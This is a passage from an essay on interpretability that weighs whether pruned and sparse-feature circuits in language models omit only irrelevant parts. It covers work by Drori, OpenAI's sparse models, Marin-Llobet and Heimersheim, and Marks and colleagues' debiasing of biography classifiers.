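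Pruning can also change what the remaining nodes do. In one of Drori's circuits, a node signalled whether a sentence was a question, which it did not do in the intact model. In another, a head spread its attention evenly over the sentence, whereas in the intact model it attended strongly to the name. The circuit still worked without that attention pattern because it kept only nodes that respond strongly to names. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports a related failure in a toy model, where a transcoder replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps and still matched the behaviour.

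Drori's most direct evidence comes from pruning a model 100 times, from different random starting points, and then testing the resulting circuits on a different kind of sentence. The training sentences were like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", which should continue with "him", and 77 runs reached the target loss. The two people in these sentences always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite of the second. When both names had the same gender, the intact model was right on 81% of sentences, but many of the circuits nearly always chose the wrong pronoun because they had omitted whatever the model uses to get such sentences right.

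These results don't refute OpenAI's circuits. Drori mostly used zero ablation, which gave him smaller circuits, but he later thought mean ablation might have been more faithful. With mean ablation, even matching a pronoun to a name took about 100 nodes. He also confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits than dense ones, though the difference was less clear on a task about question marks. He blames the pruning method rather than sparse training, and says somebody should repeat the size comparison with a more faithful method.

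One of OpenAI's own circuits correctly predicted a mistake the model made on new inputs. The circuit determines whether a list closes with one bracket or two by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the text so far. Gao and colleagues inferred that a very long list would dilute the signal, so the model would treat a nested list as a flat one. The intact model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. Adding an unmatched bracket in a comment before the list also caused the intact model to make an error.

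Neither irrelevance nor convenience fully justifies one omission from the same circuit. Attention heads in layers 2 and 3 both write the nesting signal. Removing layer 3's contribution raised the average loss on ordinary code by 0.004, but replacing it with a scaled copy of layer 2's raised the loss by only 0.0007. Gao and colleagues therefore dropped the layer 3 heads from the circuit and strengthened layer 2's signal to compensate, "mostly for simplicity". Layer 3 makes a difference, so Strevens's account would not let us simply leave it out. But once we know layer 2's signal, layer 3's adds little information. A causal abstraction with one variable for their combined signal would include both contributions and be nearly exact.

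Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested claims about individual weights in one of OpenAI's models, on general code rather than a single task. A language model wrote a short rule for where each weight matters, such as at the words "import" and "from". The researchers then removed the weight everywhere except where the rule applied and, in a second test, only where it applied. If the rule is right, the first removal should do almost no harm, and the second should do nearly as much harm as removing the weight everywhere. They rejected rules that covered more than half the text.

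For about 15% of the sampled nonzero weights, a rule reliably accounted for at least three-quarters of the weight's effect on new text, compared with 0.4% in Pythia-70m, a small dense model. This is better evidence of irrelevance than exists for most circuits, because each rule specifies where the weight can be left out. But the researchers tested one weight at a time. A natural next step would be to remove many weights at once, each wherever it is irrelevant under its rule, and see whether the small errors add up.

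The evidence shows that OpenAI's circuits contain components that matter, and the bracket circuit helps predict mistakes. The evidence doesn't yet show that everything outside a circuit is irrelevant, because resampling remains a problem and nobody has reported restoring the omitted nodes in random or adversarial groups. Comparing circuits from repeated searches would take little extra work, since Gao and colleagues already ran 256 prunings for each model and task to tune the settings. The purpose test would need new experiments. One group could look for the nodes that make a difference to closing strings with the aim of predicting errors, and another with the aim of disabling the skill.

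### Features that a person judged irrelevant

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) use "irrelevant" in a different sense in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They build circuits from the latents of sparse autoencoders, which they call features, and add error nodes for what the autoencoders miss. They estimate how much each node affects the behaviour and keep those above a threshold. On subject-verb agreement tasks, about 100 nodes accounted for most of Pythia-70m's performance, whereas explaining half of it with neurons took around 1,500.

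For a closer study, they raised the threshold until the circuit was small enough for a person to label every node. The resulting circuit for Pythia had 86 nodes and a faithfulness of 0.21, so it left out most of what produces the behaviour. They left this out to limit the work of annotation, which is a pragmatic justification. The labelled circuit still shows a plausible route by which the model carries the subject's number past a clause such as "that the teacher sees", but it cannot show that the other routes don't matter.

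Marks and colleagues applied their method to classifiers that had learned to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so a classifier could rely on gender instead of profession. The circuits they found had 67 features for a classifier built on Pythia and 46 for one built on Gemma 2 2B. They inspected every feature and judged 55 of the 67 and 43 of the 46 irrelevant to the task. They then ablated those features and, in a further step, retrained the last layer on the same biased data.

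The table gives accuracy on a balanced set of biographies. The gender columns show how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, where 50% means the answer no longer depends on gender.

| Classifier | Pythia: profession | Pythia: gender | Gemma: profession | Gemma: gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 67.7% | 81.9% |
| Features ablated | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% | 51.5% |
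| Ablated and retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 95.0% | 52.4% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 95.0% | 50.6% |

Ablating the same number of random features had almost no effect, so the choice of features mattered. For Pythia, ablating the features that humans chose also did as well on profession as ablating those with the largest effects on gender, which had to be identified using labelled balanced data.

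The ablation worked because the gender features were causally relevant to the classifier. They were irrelevant only to its intended task. Strevens would have to include them in an explanation of the original classifier's decisions, and an explanation that listed only the 12 remaining features in Pythia would describe a different classifier. An auditor needs the gender features to explain why a female professor was misclassified, and an engineer needs them to know what to remove.

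This comes close to the purpose test, because the auditor and the engineer use the same facts about what affects the classifier for different purposes. But Marks and colleagues ran the search for only one purpose, so the example illustrates the prediction without testing it. A proper test would have a separate group search the original classifier for each purpose, then compare the features the groups find to be difference-makers.

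The improvement in the classifiers is strong evidence that the circuits are useful, and the comparison with random features shows that the deleted group made a difference. The improvement is much weaker evidence about individual features, because Marks and colleagues deleted 55 or 43 at once. Restoring the features one at a time would show which carried the bias and which the annotator could have kept. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that labels may vary between annotators and between tasks. Having several people judge the same features would measure the variation between annotators. If they then judged the features for a different task, such as predicting gender, many of their judgements of relevance should reverse, even though every feature would still do the same thing in the original classifier.
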